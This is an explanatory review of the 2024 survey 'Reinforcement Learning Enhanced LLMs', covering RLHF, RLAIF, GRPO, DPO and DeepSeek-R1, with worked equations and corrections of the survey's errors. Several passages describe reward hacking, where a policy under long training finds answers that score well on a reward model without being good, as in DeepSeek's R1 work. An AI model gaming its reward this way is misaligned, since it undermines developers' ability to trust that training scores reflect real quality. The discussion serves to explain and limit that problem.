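# "Reinforcement Learning Enhanced LLMs: A Survey" by Wang and coauthors (2024): contents, accuracy and place among surveys

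## What the survey covers and how it sorts language models

*Reinforcement Learning Enhanced LLMs* (2024), by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, reviews methods that use rewards or preferences to change how a pretrained large language model (LLM) answers. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. This makes it fluent, but it doesn't reliably make it follow instructions, refuse dangerous requests or get sums right. Developers work on these in post-training, which usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example answers. Many then use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model writes its own answers and learns from the scores they get. The survey covers RL and some methods that learn from pairs of better and worse answers without using RL in the strict sense.

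Shuhe Wang is the first of ten authors. The others, in alphabetical order, are Eduard Hovy, Runyi Hu, Jiwei Li, Xiaoya Li, Guoyin Wang, Fei Wu, Jie Zhang, Shengyu Zhang and Tianwei Zhang. The authors are affiliated with the University of Melbourne, Zhejiang University, two institutes of Singapore's research agency A*STAR, Nanyang Technological University and the University of Washington. Shuhe Wang posted the paper on the preprint server arXiv on 5 December 2024 and replaced it on 17 December and again on 24 February 2025. The authors seem to count only the February text as a real revision, since a footnote labels it "Version 2" although it is the third on the server, and the December replacement has exactly the same file size as the original. The paper also has a project page on GitHub.

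The survey is probably still a preprint. Its arXiv record had no journal reference in September 2025, and a paper index still listed arXiv as its venue in April 2026. This is weak evidence, because authors don't always update such records.

### Reinforcement learning terms applied to text

Section 2 of the survey introduces the vocabulary of reinforcement learning with a toy example. A robot stands in the bottom-left cell of a grid and has to reach the top-right cell. The robot is the agent, the grid is the environment, and the robot's current cell is the state. At each step the robot takes an action, up or right, and receives a reward. At the start, the reward is +5 for moving right and −1 for moving up. The policy assigns a probability to each possible action, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over the whole walk.

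Wang and colleagues apply these terms to language models. The model is the policy, the text so far is the state, and the next token is the action. Adding that token to the text produces the next state. The reward is a score for the whole answer, given once it is complete. They don't say what counts as the environment, but it has little role here because no chance is involved in moving from one state to the next.

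The robot in the grid gets a score after every step, but a model that writes a 500-token answer takes 500 actions and gets only one score at the end, which doesn't show which tokens earned it. The mapping from grid to text also assumes that this score comes from "a pre-trained reward model", a second network that grades answers.

According to the survey, models are trained with scores because SFT is too rigid. SFT trains the model towards one fixed answer and penalises synonyms, even when a summary or letter could be worded well in many ways. A score can reward any good wording. SFT also involves no direct human judgement of what the model itself writes.

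The survey's standard example of the whole process is InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI described in 2022. OpenAI first fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers written by labelers. Labelers then compared the fine-tuned model's outputs and chose the ones they preferred, and OpenAI trained a 6-billion-parameter reward model to predict those choices. In the last step, the fine-tuned model generated new answers, the reward model scored each one, and proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusted the fine-tuned model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. This made the model worse at some public language tests, which OpenAI tried to correct by mixing some of the pretraining objective back in. People preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

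### The plan of the survey and its main division

Section 3 describes individual models. Section 4 covers reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind InstructGPT, and Section 5 covers reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a language model makes the judgements instead of people. Section 6 discusses problems common to both, such as reward models given unfamiliar text, scores that are hard to interpret, safety, and the testing of reward models. Section 7 explains direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy directly on preference pairs, and Section 8 analyses DPO and its variants. Section 9 is a one-paragraph conclusion. The first version's introduction describes Section 8 as a summary of current challenges and opportunities, but in the February 2025 text Section 8 is the DPO analysis, and there is no section on open challenges.

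This plan is based on a division of approaches into two families, which Wang and colleagues state at the start of Section 3. The "traditional" approaches, RLHF and RLAIF, require a trained reward model and a complicated, often unstable optimisation with algorithms such as PPO. The survey's examples are InstructGPT, GPT-4 and Claude 3. Wang and colleagues write that the "simplified" approaches, DPO and the related reward-aware preference optimization (RPO), "discard the reward model". Their examples are Llama 3, Qwen2 and Nemotron-4 340B.

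An overview table then gives each model a developer, a size and a list of methods. It had 18 models in December 2024 and has 20 in the February text. Nine of them give a fair picture of the range:

| Model | Developer | Methods listed | Detail from the model's entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | OpenAI | RLHF, PPO | Human comparisons train the reward model |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | RLHF, PPO, RBRM | A GPT-4 classifier also grades refusals against a written rubric |
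| Claude 3 | Anthropic | RLAIF | Human labels for helpfulness, AI labels for harmlessness |
| DeepSeek-V2 | DeepSeek | GRPO | One stage for reasoning, a second for human preferences |
| Phi-3 | Microsoft | DPO | Unwanted outputs serve as the rejected answers |
| Zephyr 141B | Argilla, KAIST and Hugging Face | ORPO | Adds a preference penalty to the SFT loss |
| Nemotron-4 340B | NVIDIA | DPO, RPO | Over 98% of the alignment data is synthetic |
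| Llama 3 | Meta | DPO | Six rounds of SFT followed by DPO |
| o1 | OpenAI | RL through CoT | Long internal reasoning before the answer |

Ten of the 20 models have an RLHF or RLAIF label, and six have a DPO-type label. DeepSeek-V2 has only the name of its algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which scores each answer against other answers to the same prompt. The remaining three have the label "RL through CoT", where CoT is chain of thought, the step-by-step working that a model writes before its final answer.

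### DeepSeek-R1 and the February 2025 revision

Two of those three are new in the February text. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model whose weights anyone could download, and Wang and coauthors revised their survey around it a month later. The first sentence of the new abstract presents DeepSeek-R1 as the prime example of what reinforcement learning can do. They also wrote a new introduction and added entries for R1 and for Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, at the start of Section 3, before InstructGPT. The new abstract lists the same parts as the old one: basics, popular models, RLHF and RLAIF, and DPO. R1 is therefore described among the models, but there is no separate section on its central method.

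That method depends on verifiable rewards, which come from an automatic check instead of a judgement of quality. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes two such checks. For a mathematics problem with a definite result, the model must put its final answer in a set format, such as a box, and a simple rule compares it with the known answer. For a programming problem, a compiler runs the code against prepared test cases. According to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*, a correct solution scores 1 and anything else scores 0. DeepSeek added a second reward for enclosing the working between markers that separate it from the answer, but neither reward grades the working itself.

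DeepSeek avoided a learned reward model on these tasks because of reward hacking. A reward model only approximates what people want, and a policy under long training tends to find answers that score well without being good. The researchers saw this happen in large-scale training. A rule that compares two numbers is much harder to exploit, and it needs no retraining as the policy changes. But such rules cover only a narrow range of tasks, and none exists for judging whether an essay is good.

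The purest case is R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained from the pretrained model DeepSeek-V3-Base with GRPO and these rule-based rewards, without SFT first. According to the survey, its score on AIME 2024, a competition for strong American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training, and to 86.7% with majority voting. All three numbers match the January 2025 version of *DeepSeek-R1*. The first two are averages over repeated attempts at each problem. For the third, the researchers sampled 64 answers per problem and took the most common one, which was right on 26 problems out of only 30. An early version of OpenAI's o1 scored 74.4% on single answers, slightly above R1-Zero, and 83.3% with voting, slightly below it.

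The middle number was correct when the survey was written but is now out of date. In the revised version of *DeepSeek-R1*, the single-answer score is 77.9%, and the other two, 15.6% and 86.7%, are unchanged. The paper also appeared in *Nature* in September 2025, and Nature Asia's press release gives 77.9%. R1-Zero's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose too, from 73.3% to 75.8%, while its results on three other mathematics and coding tests are the same in both versions. Longer answers may be the reason, though this is a guess. The January evaluation cut answers off at 32,768 tokens, and the revised paper describes a training run in which performance jumped when DeepSeek raised the limit to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200 of 10,400.

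The same model scored 15.6% before reinforcement learning, so the rise is not in doubt, but it is harder to tell how much of it to credit to reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-V3-Base had already been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, and *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that the base model's web data contained many answers written by OpenAI models. Guo and colleagues say that pretraining gave the model the ability to produce plausible solutions, and that reinforcement learning then picked out and strengthened the good ones.

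R1-Zero was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek built R1 itself in four stages.

1. The researchers fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3-Base on a few thousand examples of long, readable reasoning, each ending in a summary. They call this the cold start.
2. They ran reinforcement learning on mathematics, code, science and logic with rule-based rewards, as for R1-Zero. They added a reward for the share of words in the right language, which cost a little accuracy.
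3. They sampled many answers from the resulting model and kept only the correct ones, about 600,000 in all. To these they added about 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions and other general tasks, and then fine-tuned on the whole set.
4. They ran reinforcement learning again on prompts of every kind, with rule-based rewards for reasoning and learned reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness.

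In the third stage, the fine-tuning starts over from DeepSeek-V3-Base, and the second-stage model contributes only its answers. Another review, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), wrongly describes the fine-tuning as continuing from the second-stage model.

In the revised paper, DeepSeek published scores for each stage, which show what each kind of reward improved. After the cold start, the model scored 59.0% on AIME, well below R1-Zero. The second stage, which used only rule-based rewards, raised the score to 74.0%, and the third raised it to 78.1%. The fourth stage added less than two points, to reach 79.8%. That stage helped much more on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model compares answers to everyday requests, raising the score from 62.1% to 87.6%. Guo and colleagues used the reward models for only the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps, because they found that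 more steps with them could lead to reward hacking. They introduced general instruction data in the same 400 steps, so the jump can't be credited to the reward models alone.

### Where the division breaks down

The weakest part of the two-family scheme is its examples. All three models that Wang and colleagues list as trained without a reward model were in fact trained with one.

The survey contradicts itself on Llama 3. Its entry states that Meta trains a reward model in each of six rounds. Meta's own report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), calls a reward model and a language model the "backbone" of post-training. For each prompt, Meta sampled between 10 and 30 answers from its latest model, used the reward model to pick the best one, and used the selected answers for SFT. The reward model also helped to filter the training data for quality. Only the DPO step that followed did not use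 the reward model, because DPO learned directly from answers that people had compared. Meta also tried PPO, but chose DPO because it needed less computing power and performed better, especially at following instructions.

The survey's entry on Llama 3 has two smaller errors. Meta trained the reward model on all the preference data it had and used the newest batches for DPO, but the entry describes each round's reward model as learning from newly collected preference data. Meta averaged models from experiments with different data and settings at each stage of training, whereas the entry describes the final model as an average of the outputs from all rounds.

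Alibaba's Qwen2 is a similar case. According to its entry, Alibaba first applied DPO to a fixed set of preference pairs, then to new ones. To make the new pairs, the current model wrote several answers to a prompt, and a reward model selected one as the better and one as the worse. Training therefore used a reward model to select data, although the DPO loss function doesn't include one.

With Nemotron-4 340B even the loss function contains one. The survey's entry describes RPO as a fix for a blind spot in DPO, which knows only that one answer beat another and not by how much. That is right as far as it goes. The entry then explains that RPO uses an "implicit reward" from the policy to approximate the gap in quality, and it leaves out where the gap comes from. The loss in NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) makes this plain:

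$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RPO}} = \mathbb{D}\Big[\hat r(x,y_c) - \hat r(x,y_l)\;\Big\|\;\eta\big(r^*(x,y_c)-r^*(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

where the implicit reward $\hat r$ of any answer $y$ is

$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta\big(\log\pi(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ the chosen answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. $\pi$ is the policy in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ a frozen reference copy. The expression to the left of the bars, called the implicit reward gap, measures how far training has moved the policy towards the chosen answer and away from the rejected one, scaled by $\beta$. On the right, $r^*$ is the score from a reward model, and NVIDIA set the factor $\eta$ to 1. $\mathbb{D}$ is a distance that falls to zero when the two sides agree. RPO therefore trains the policy to reproduce the reward model's gap, so it needs a reward model.

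Suppose the reward model scores one pair of answers 0.2 apart and another pair 3 apart. NVIDIA's distance first converts these gaps into probabilities with the logistic function, which gives about 55% and 95%. RPO then pushes the first pair only slightly apart and the second pair much further. DPO treats both pairs alike, and NVIDIA found that it needlessly made the model "unlearn" rejected answers that were nearly as good as the chosen ones. On the IFEval test, three rounds of RPO after DPO raised the share of prompts on which the model met every instruction from 61.7% to 79.9%.

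NVIDIA also used its reward model to rank most of the synthetic preference pairs and to select good chosen answers for the DPO round where no known correct answer was available. It trained the reward model on about 10,000 human-annotated examples. Phi-3, Hermes 3 and Zephyr 141B, which are also in the survey's table, are better candidates for models trained without a reward model. The entries for the first two mention no reward model, and the entry for Zephyr states that its method, odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO), needs none.

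The three models labelled "RL through CoT" (R1, o1 and Kimi k1.5) are misfits for a different reason. The label describes the text that the model learns to produce, not who or what scores that text or how the scores change the policy. R1 learned through GRPO, the same method that the table lists for DeepSeek-V2. Most of its reward came from automatic checks, which belong to neither family because they involve full reinforcement learning but no trained reward model or preference pairs. In its last 400 steps, R1 also had a reward model for helpfulness, which DeepSeek trained on 66,000 pairs judged by another of its models, DeepSeek-V3. That is RLAIF by the survey's own definition. The survey's entry for o1 describes large-scale reinforcement learning on the chain of thought, with no preference training on that hidden reasoning, but gives no source for the reward.

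Part of the problem is that one column of the table mixes different kinds of information. RLHF and RLAIF indicate who judges the answers. PPO and GRPO are algorithms for learning from scores, DPO and RPO are losses over pairs of answers, and CoT is a style of output. A model can combine all of these kinds, and several methods in the survey's later sections combine them. Section 5, on RLAIF, includes a variant in which a language model scores each answer directly, without a trained reward model, and self-rewarding language models, which grade their own answers and then learn from the grades through DPO. Section 7 covers methods meant to bypass the reward model, but one of them, RSO, starts by building a model that ranks answers by reward.

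## Training with a reward model: human feedback, AI feedback and known problems

Sections 4 to 6 of the survey cover RLHF and RLAIF almost entirely in words. Their only equation is for a safety method, so readers will need other papers for the mathematics of the basic procedure.

### From comparisons to scores

A comparison shows which of two answers a person preferred, but reinforcement learning needs a number for each answer. The Bradley–Terry model connects the two. It turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a person will prefer one answer to the other:

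$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred answer, $y_l$ the rejected one, $r$ the reward model's score and $\sigma$ the logistic function. The training loss is the negative logarithm of this probability. If the reward model scores the preferred answer 2 and the rejected one 1, the probability is 73% and the loss is 0.31. If it swaps the scores, the probability falls to 27% and the loss rises to 1.31.

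Only the difference between the scores matters. Scores of 102 and 101 also give 73%, so a score has no meaning by itself. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) point out in *HelpSteer2* that scores are therefore comparable only between answers to the same prompt.

OpenAI used this loss for InstructGPT, as described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Labelers ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, so they kept the pairs from each prompt together. In a separate experiment, reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labelers whose data they had learned from, and 69.6% of those made by other labelers. Labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so a reward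 model had little room to do better.

### From scores to a new policy

To limit reward hacking, OpenAI subtracted from the score a penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model that training started from:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The average is over prompts and over answers that the policy $\pi$ generates. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen starting model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and the policy is 20 times as likely as the starting model to generate an answer, the penalty is 0.1 × log 20, or about 0.3, which reduces a score of 2 to 1.7.

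PPO turns this objective into changes to the model's weights. It first estimates an advantage $\hat A_t$ for each token, which measures how much better things went than expected. The expectation comes from a critic, a second network that learns to predict rewards. PPO then maximises

$$\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)$$

where $\rho_t$ is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the version that wrote the answer. With $\epsilon$ at 0.2 and an advantage of +1, the objective rises until $\rho_t$ reaches 1.2 and then stays flat, so one batch of answers gives the policy no reason to move further. With an advantage of −1, the flat part lies below 0.8. If a bad token has become more likely, the minimum selects the unclipped term, and training still pushes the token back down.

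GRPO, which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), keeps the clipping and drops the critic. It turns an answer's reward $R_i$ into an advantage by comparing it with the rewards of all $G$ answers to the same prompt:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

Rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1 have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage. If only one of the four answers is right, it gets +1.73 and the others get −0.58 each. If all four are right, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the size of the differences between rewards, so 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51 give the same advantages as 1, 0, 0 and 1. A right-or-wrong check can't produce such small differences,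 but a learned reward model can, and the division can then turn noise into a strong training signal.

As *Part I* (2025) explains, GRPO also puts the KL penalty directly into the loss instead of into the reward. The original version of GRPO averages over the tokens of each answer before it averages over answers, so each token in a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens has a tenth of the weight of a token in a wrong answer of 100. According to *PrAg-PO* (2026), most reinforcement learning libraries now weight all tokens equally, which assigns credit more fairly when the reasoning is long. Section 4 of the survey names PPO and an older algorithm, trust region policy optimization, but not GRPO.

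### Errors in the survey's account of datasets

The survey lists two datasets as human feedback for reward models. By the survey's account, the first, Skywork-Reward, has 80,000 preference pairs selected from 378,000. The second, TÜLU-V2-mix, is actually a supervised fine-tuning dataset and contains no preference pairs. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Camels in a Changing Climate* as 326,154 examples, many of them written by GPT models. They took the preference pairs for their DPO training from another dataset, UltraFeedback.

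Wang and colleagues also say that TÜLU-V2-mix strongly emphasizes multilingual tasks. Ivison and colleagues concluded that it was worse for multilingual ability than their previous mixture. On a multilingual question-answering test, their 7-billion-parameter model scored 52.9 with the old mixture and 46.4 with the new one, and their two larger models also scored lower with the new one.

The survey also wrongly places HelpSteer2 under AI feedback. About 1,000 people in the United States rated the answers, with at least three people rating each one for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The survey instead lists fluency, relevance, creativity and safety. It also says the answers came from GPT-3.5 and Claude, but NVIDIA's own models wrote 86% of them, and the rest came from the open model Mixtral and from human writers. To make HelpSteer2 useful to businesses, NVIDIA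 avoided answers from companies such as OpenAI, whose terms forbid customers to use those answers to develop competing models.

The entry on OffsetBias, a dataset meant to correct the biases of AI judges, lists six types of bias: content, style, informativeness, safety, creativity and length. Only length is right. The other five in the original, by Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024), in *OffsetBias*, are preferences for:

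- specific-looking details such as figures and citations (concreteness);
- invented content when the user forgot to attach a text (empty reference);
- continuing the user's text instead of following the instruction (content continuation);
- answering a question inside that text instead of the main one (nested instruction);
- commonly known facts over what the user asked for (familiar knowledge).

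The survey reprints the original figure of the six types of bias. To counter them, Park and colleagues built 8,504 pairs of answers in which the bad one looks attractive but contains a serious error. GPT-4 wrote most of the bad answers and Claude 3 Opus the rest.

### Three forms of AI feedback

RLAIF began with Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022. In its first phase, a model answers a prompt, criticises its answer using a written principle and rewrites it, and the developers fine-tune the model on the rewritten answers. In the second phase, an AI judges which of two answers is less harmful, while people judge which is more helpful. One reward model learns from both sets of judgements and then guides reinforcement learning. The survey leaves out the human judgements when it describes the method under safety, but includes them in its entry on Claude 3.

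Constitutional AI didn't test whether AI feedback works as well as human feedback. Later work did, and the survey sorts it into three forms.

In the first form, a strong model's judgements become a dataset. For *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) collected 63,967 instructions and had four models, chosen at random from 17, answer each one. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5 for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, with a reason for each score. It processed the four answers together to keep the scoring consistent. A reward model trained on these scores alone predicted human choices in four other datasets 66.8% of the time, and adding human-labelled data raised this to 71.0%. The researchers then used the stronger reward model and PPO to train a 13-billion-parameter chat model, raising its average win rate on three benchmarks from 52.9% to 69.7%.

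GPT-4 was also the judge on those benchmarks, so Cui and colleagues had people judge 266 of the comparisons. The trained model's average win rate was similar with both, at 64.3% for people and 67.3% for GPT-4, but their judgements differed widely on some benchmarks. On one, people preferred the trained model 46% of the time and GPT-4 preferred it 61% of the time. On another, people preferred it 68% of the time and GPT-4 57%.

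In the second form, a language model acts as the reward function. The survey's main example is *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023), a Google paper that tested two versions. In the standard version, PaLM 2 reads two answers, and the researchers record the probabilities it gives to the tokens "1" and "2". Because the model tends to favour one position, they repeat each comparison with the answers swapped and average the results. A reward model trained on these probabilities then scores answers during reinforcement learning. The direct version has no reward model. PaLM 2 rates each new answer from 1 to 10, and the reward is the average rating weighted by probability, rescaled to between −1 and 1. If PaLM 2 puts half its probability on 7 and half on 8, for example, the average is 7.5 before rescaling. Both versions used a variant of REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm than PPO, although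 the survey's entry mentions PPO.

Human evaluators then compared the results:

| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF preferred to SFT | 73% | 64% |
| RLAIF preferred to SFT | 71% | 63% |
| RLAIF preferred to RLHF | 50% | 52% |
| Direct RLAIF preferred to SFT | 74% | 66% |

In a separate harmlessness test, evaluators rated 88% of the RLAIF model's answers harmless, against 76% for RLHF and 64% for SFT. The direct version used a much smaller judge than the standard one. Evaluators preferred its summaries to those of SFT 74% of the time, compared with 68% when the same small judge was used to train a reward model. This judge matched human choices only 62.7% of the time, so even a fairly poor judge can improve a model. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

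The survey puts several quite different methods under the same heading. ELLM, Eureka and Text2Reward use a language model to design rewards for another agent, often a robot, and do not train the language model itself. In Eureka, for example, GPT-4 writes the code for a reward function, an agent trains on it, and the system revises the code based on how well the agent did. These methods belong to work that uses language models to improve reinforcement learning. *Survey on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reviews that field and lists "reward designers" as one of four roles for language models.

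In the third form, the model judges itself. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 example answers and 1,630 example evaluations. The model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and marked each one out of five for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. The researchers paired the best and worst answers to each prompt, trained the model on these preference pairs with DPO, and repeated the process with the improved model. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, the win rate rose from 9.9% to 15.4% and then 20.4%. The model's agreement with human rankings when judging answers also rose slightly, from 78.7% to 81.7%.

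The survey's claim that the final model outperformed GPT-4 is true of the June 2023 version, which scored 15.8%, but not of the March 2023 version, which scored 22.1%. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gain may come from longer answers, which AI judges tend to prefer. The average answer more than doubled in length. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) offers theoretical guarantees for a simplified version of this training, in which the reward is the log-probability that the model gives its own answer, whereas Yuan and colleagues' model marks answers against a list of criteria.

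### Unfamiliar answers and opaque scores

Section 6 of the survey covers the weaknesses of reward models, starting with their unreliability on unfamiliar text. A reward model usually learns from answers that an early version of the policy wrote. As the policy changes, its answers look less like those examples, and the reward model scores them less reliably. Lee and colleagues call such a reward model "stale". Developers can train a new one on fresh answers, but this takes time.

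The survey describes two other remedies. One adds an estimate of uncertainty to each score, so that training can rely less on high scores for unfamiliar text. The other, the Generalizable Reward Model (GRM), is meant to make the scores more reliable. A reward model usually starts as a language model, and learning preferences can weaken its general language ability. GRM keeps training it to predict text while it learns preferences, which helps it handle new wording.

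Developers can't tell from a single score, even a reliable one, why an answer received it. ArmoRM, as the survey describes it, scores an answer separately on qualities such as honesty, safety, verbosity and relevance. A gating network then weights each quality according to the prompt. A developer can see, for example, that an answer lost points for verbosity, but not why the network assigned those weights.

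Quantile reward models keep information that an average score loses. Two answers can both average 3 out of 5 even if every rater gives the first a 3, while half give the second a 1 and half give it a 5. A quantile model estimates the whole spread of scores, so a cautious developer can train on the lower end of it. Some preferences can't be represented by giving each answer a single score. If people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no three numbers can reproduce all three choices. The General Preference Representation Model, which the survey covers, handles such cycles by giving each answer a position in a space with several dimensions.

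### Safety as a constraint or a set of rules

If one score covers both helpfulness and harmlessness, a very helpful answer can make up for being dangerous. Safe RLHF separates the two. People judge them independently, and the developers train a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm. The survey gives the training objective:

$$\min_\theta \max_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \big[-J_R(\theta) + \lambda J_C(\theta)\big]$$

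$J_R$ is the policy's average reward, $J_C$ its average cost and $\theta$ its weights. The multiplier $\lambda$ sets how much harm counts against reward, and it changes during training. Suppose one policy has a reward of 3 and a cost of 2, and a safer one has a reward of 2 and a cost of −1. At $\lambda = 0.1$ the expression is −2.8 for the first and −2.1 for the second, so the harmful policy does better, since lower values are better. At $\lambda = 0.5$ the values are −2.0 and −2.5, and the safer policy does better. $\lambda$ keeps rising while the cost is above zero, so helpfulness can't outweigh harm indefinitely.

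Rule-based rewards replace broad judgements of safety with small yes-or-no questions. In the survey's example, the rule that a refusal should apologise without sounding judgemental is split into one question about the apology and one about the tone. A language model estimates the probability of each answer, and developers combine these estimates with the score from a helpfulness reward model. When the safety policy changes, they can rewrite the rules instead of collecting new comparisons. The survey reports an F1 score of 97.1, against 91.7 for a baseline trained on human feedback. An F1 score is high only if both of the rates it combines are high.

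### Testing reward models

The survey's main test for reward models is RewardBench, released in 2024. Each of its 2,985 tasks consists of a prompt, a good answer and a bad one, and a reward model passes if it scores the good answer higher. The tasks cover ordinary chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning, and the overall score is the average of these four categories. The survey gives no scores, but Wang, Dong and colleagues list those from June 2024. NVIDIA's 340-billion-parameter reward model led with 92.0%. ArmoRM reached 90.8% with only 8 billion parameters, ahead of GPT-4o at 84.7%. A model with a high average could still be much weaker in one category. A reward model from Cohere, for example, scored 97.7% on reasoning but 71.3% on difficult chat.

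Wang and colleagues also recommend Prometheus 2, an open model for judging answers, as accurate and consistent. Park and colleagues tested it on pairs in which the worse answer looks polished but doesn't follow the instruction. The larger version chose the better answer only 40.1% of the time, which is worse than guessing, compared with 79.0% for GPT-4o.

The best scores on RewardBench rose above 90% within months, leaving little room to separate strong reward models. Its successor, RewardBench 2, came out in 2025. Most of its tasks offer one good answer and three bad ones, and reward models score about 20 points lower on average than on the original.

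The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how developers now use language models as judges, both to evaluate other models and to supply rewards based on rubrics, or lists of criteria, for tasks without a checkable answer. This makes the accuracy of AI judges, which remains an open problem, more important. A statistical review also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) names two key questions about AI feedback: how closely it matches human judgement, and how its biases affect the models trained on it. RewardBench-style accuracy mainly addresses the first question. The review also describes new work on correcting large numbers of biased AI labels with a small set of good human ones. In 2023, Lee and colleagues combined human and AI feedback and found no improvement over human feedback alone.

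## Training directly on preferences: DPO and its variants

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on a fixed set of preference pairs, much as supervised fine-tuning trains it on example answers. It needs neither the reward model used in RLHF nor the new answers that the policy generates throughout PPO training. Sections 7 and 8 of the survey cover DPO and more than a dozen related methods, most in one paragraph each. They describe the DPO loss only in words, although its derivation is short.

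### Deriving the DPO loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from RLHF's objective, the reward minus a KL penalty. For any reward function $r$, the best policy has an exact formula:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

$Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The policy $\pi^*$ is the best because the objective equals $\beta \log Z(x)$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the divergence reaches its minimum, zero, only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. If the reference model gives two answers the same probability, $\beta$ is 0.1 and one answer's reward is 0.2 higher, the best policy makes that answer $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as likely as the other.

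Developers can't use this formula directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer. But they can rearrange it to express the reward through the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. With the policy in training in place of $\pi^*$, the reward model's loss becomes a loss for the policy:

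$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\hat r_w - \hat r_l\big)$$

Here $\hat r_w$ is $\beta$ times the difference between the preferred answer's log-probability under the policy and under the reference model, and $\hat r_l$ is the same quantity for the rejected answer.

The survey's entry reverses part of this argument. It describes DPO as expressing the best policy in terms of learned preference probabilities, whereas Rafailov and colleagues express the preference probabilities in terms of the policy. It also leaves the reference model out of its description of the loss, which it presents as a comparison of the two answers' likelihoods.

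Before training, the policy equals the reference model, so both terms are zero and the loss is 0.693. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training raises the preferred answer's log-probability by 2 and lowers the rejected one's by 3, the expression in brackets becomes 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5 and the loss falls to 0.474. The strength of the next update also falls, from 0.5 to 0.38 out of a maximum of 1, because DPO gives less weight to pairs that the policy already orders correctly. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting the model could degenerate.

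In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of generated text better than PPO did, and matched or beat PPO on summaries and single-turn dialogue.

### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

If the preferred answer's log-probability instead falls by 4 and the rejected one's by 9, the expression is 0.1 × (−4 + 9), which is again 0.5, and the loss is still 0.474. But the preferred answer is now about 55 times less likely than before training. The probability taken from both answers has gone to other answers, which nobody compared.

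*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls this likelihood displacement. It is harmless if the probability moves to equally good answers, but the probability can also move to answers with the opposite meaning, even when training uses a single prompt and one-token answers. *DPO-Shift* (2025) compared a model before and after DPO on test data and found large falls in the likelihood of both chosen and rejected answers. It attributes this partly to the similarity of the two answers in typical preference pairs.

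DPO-Positive (DPOP), one of the variants in the survey, adds a penalty for this. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, give its objective, which as a loss is:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPOP}} = -\log\sigma\big(\hat r_w - \hat r_l - \lambda\max(0,-\hat r_w)\big)$$

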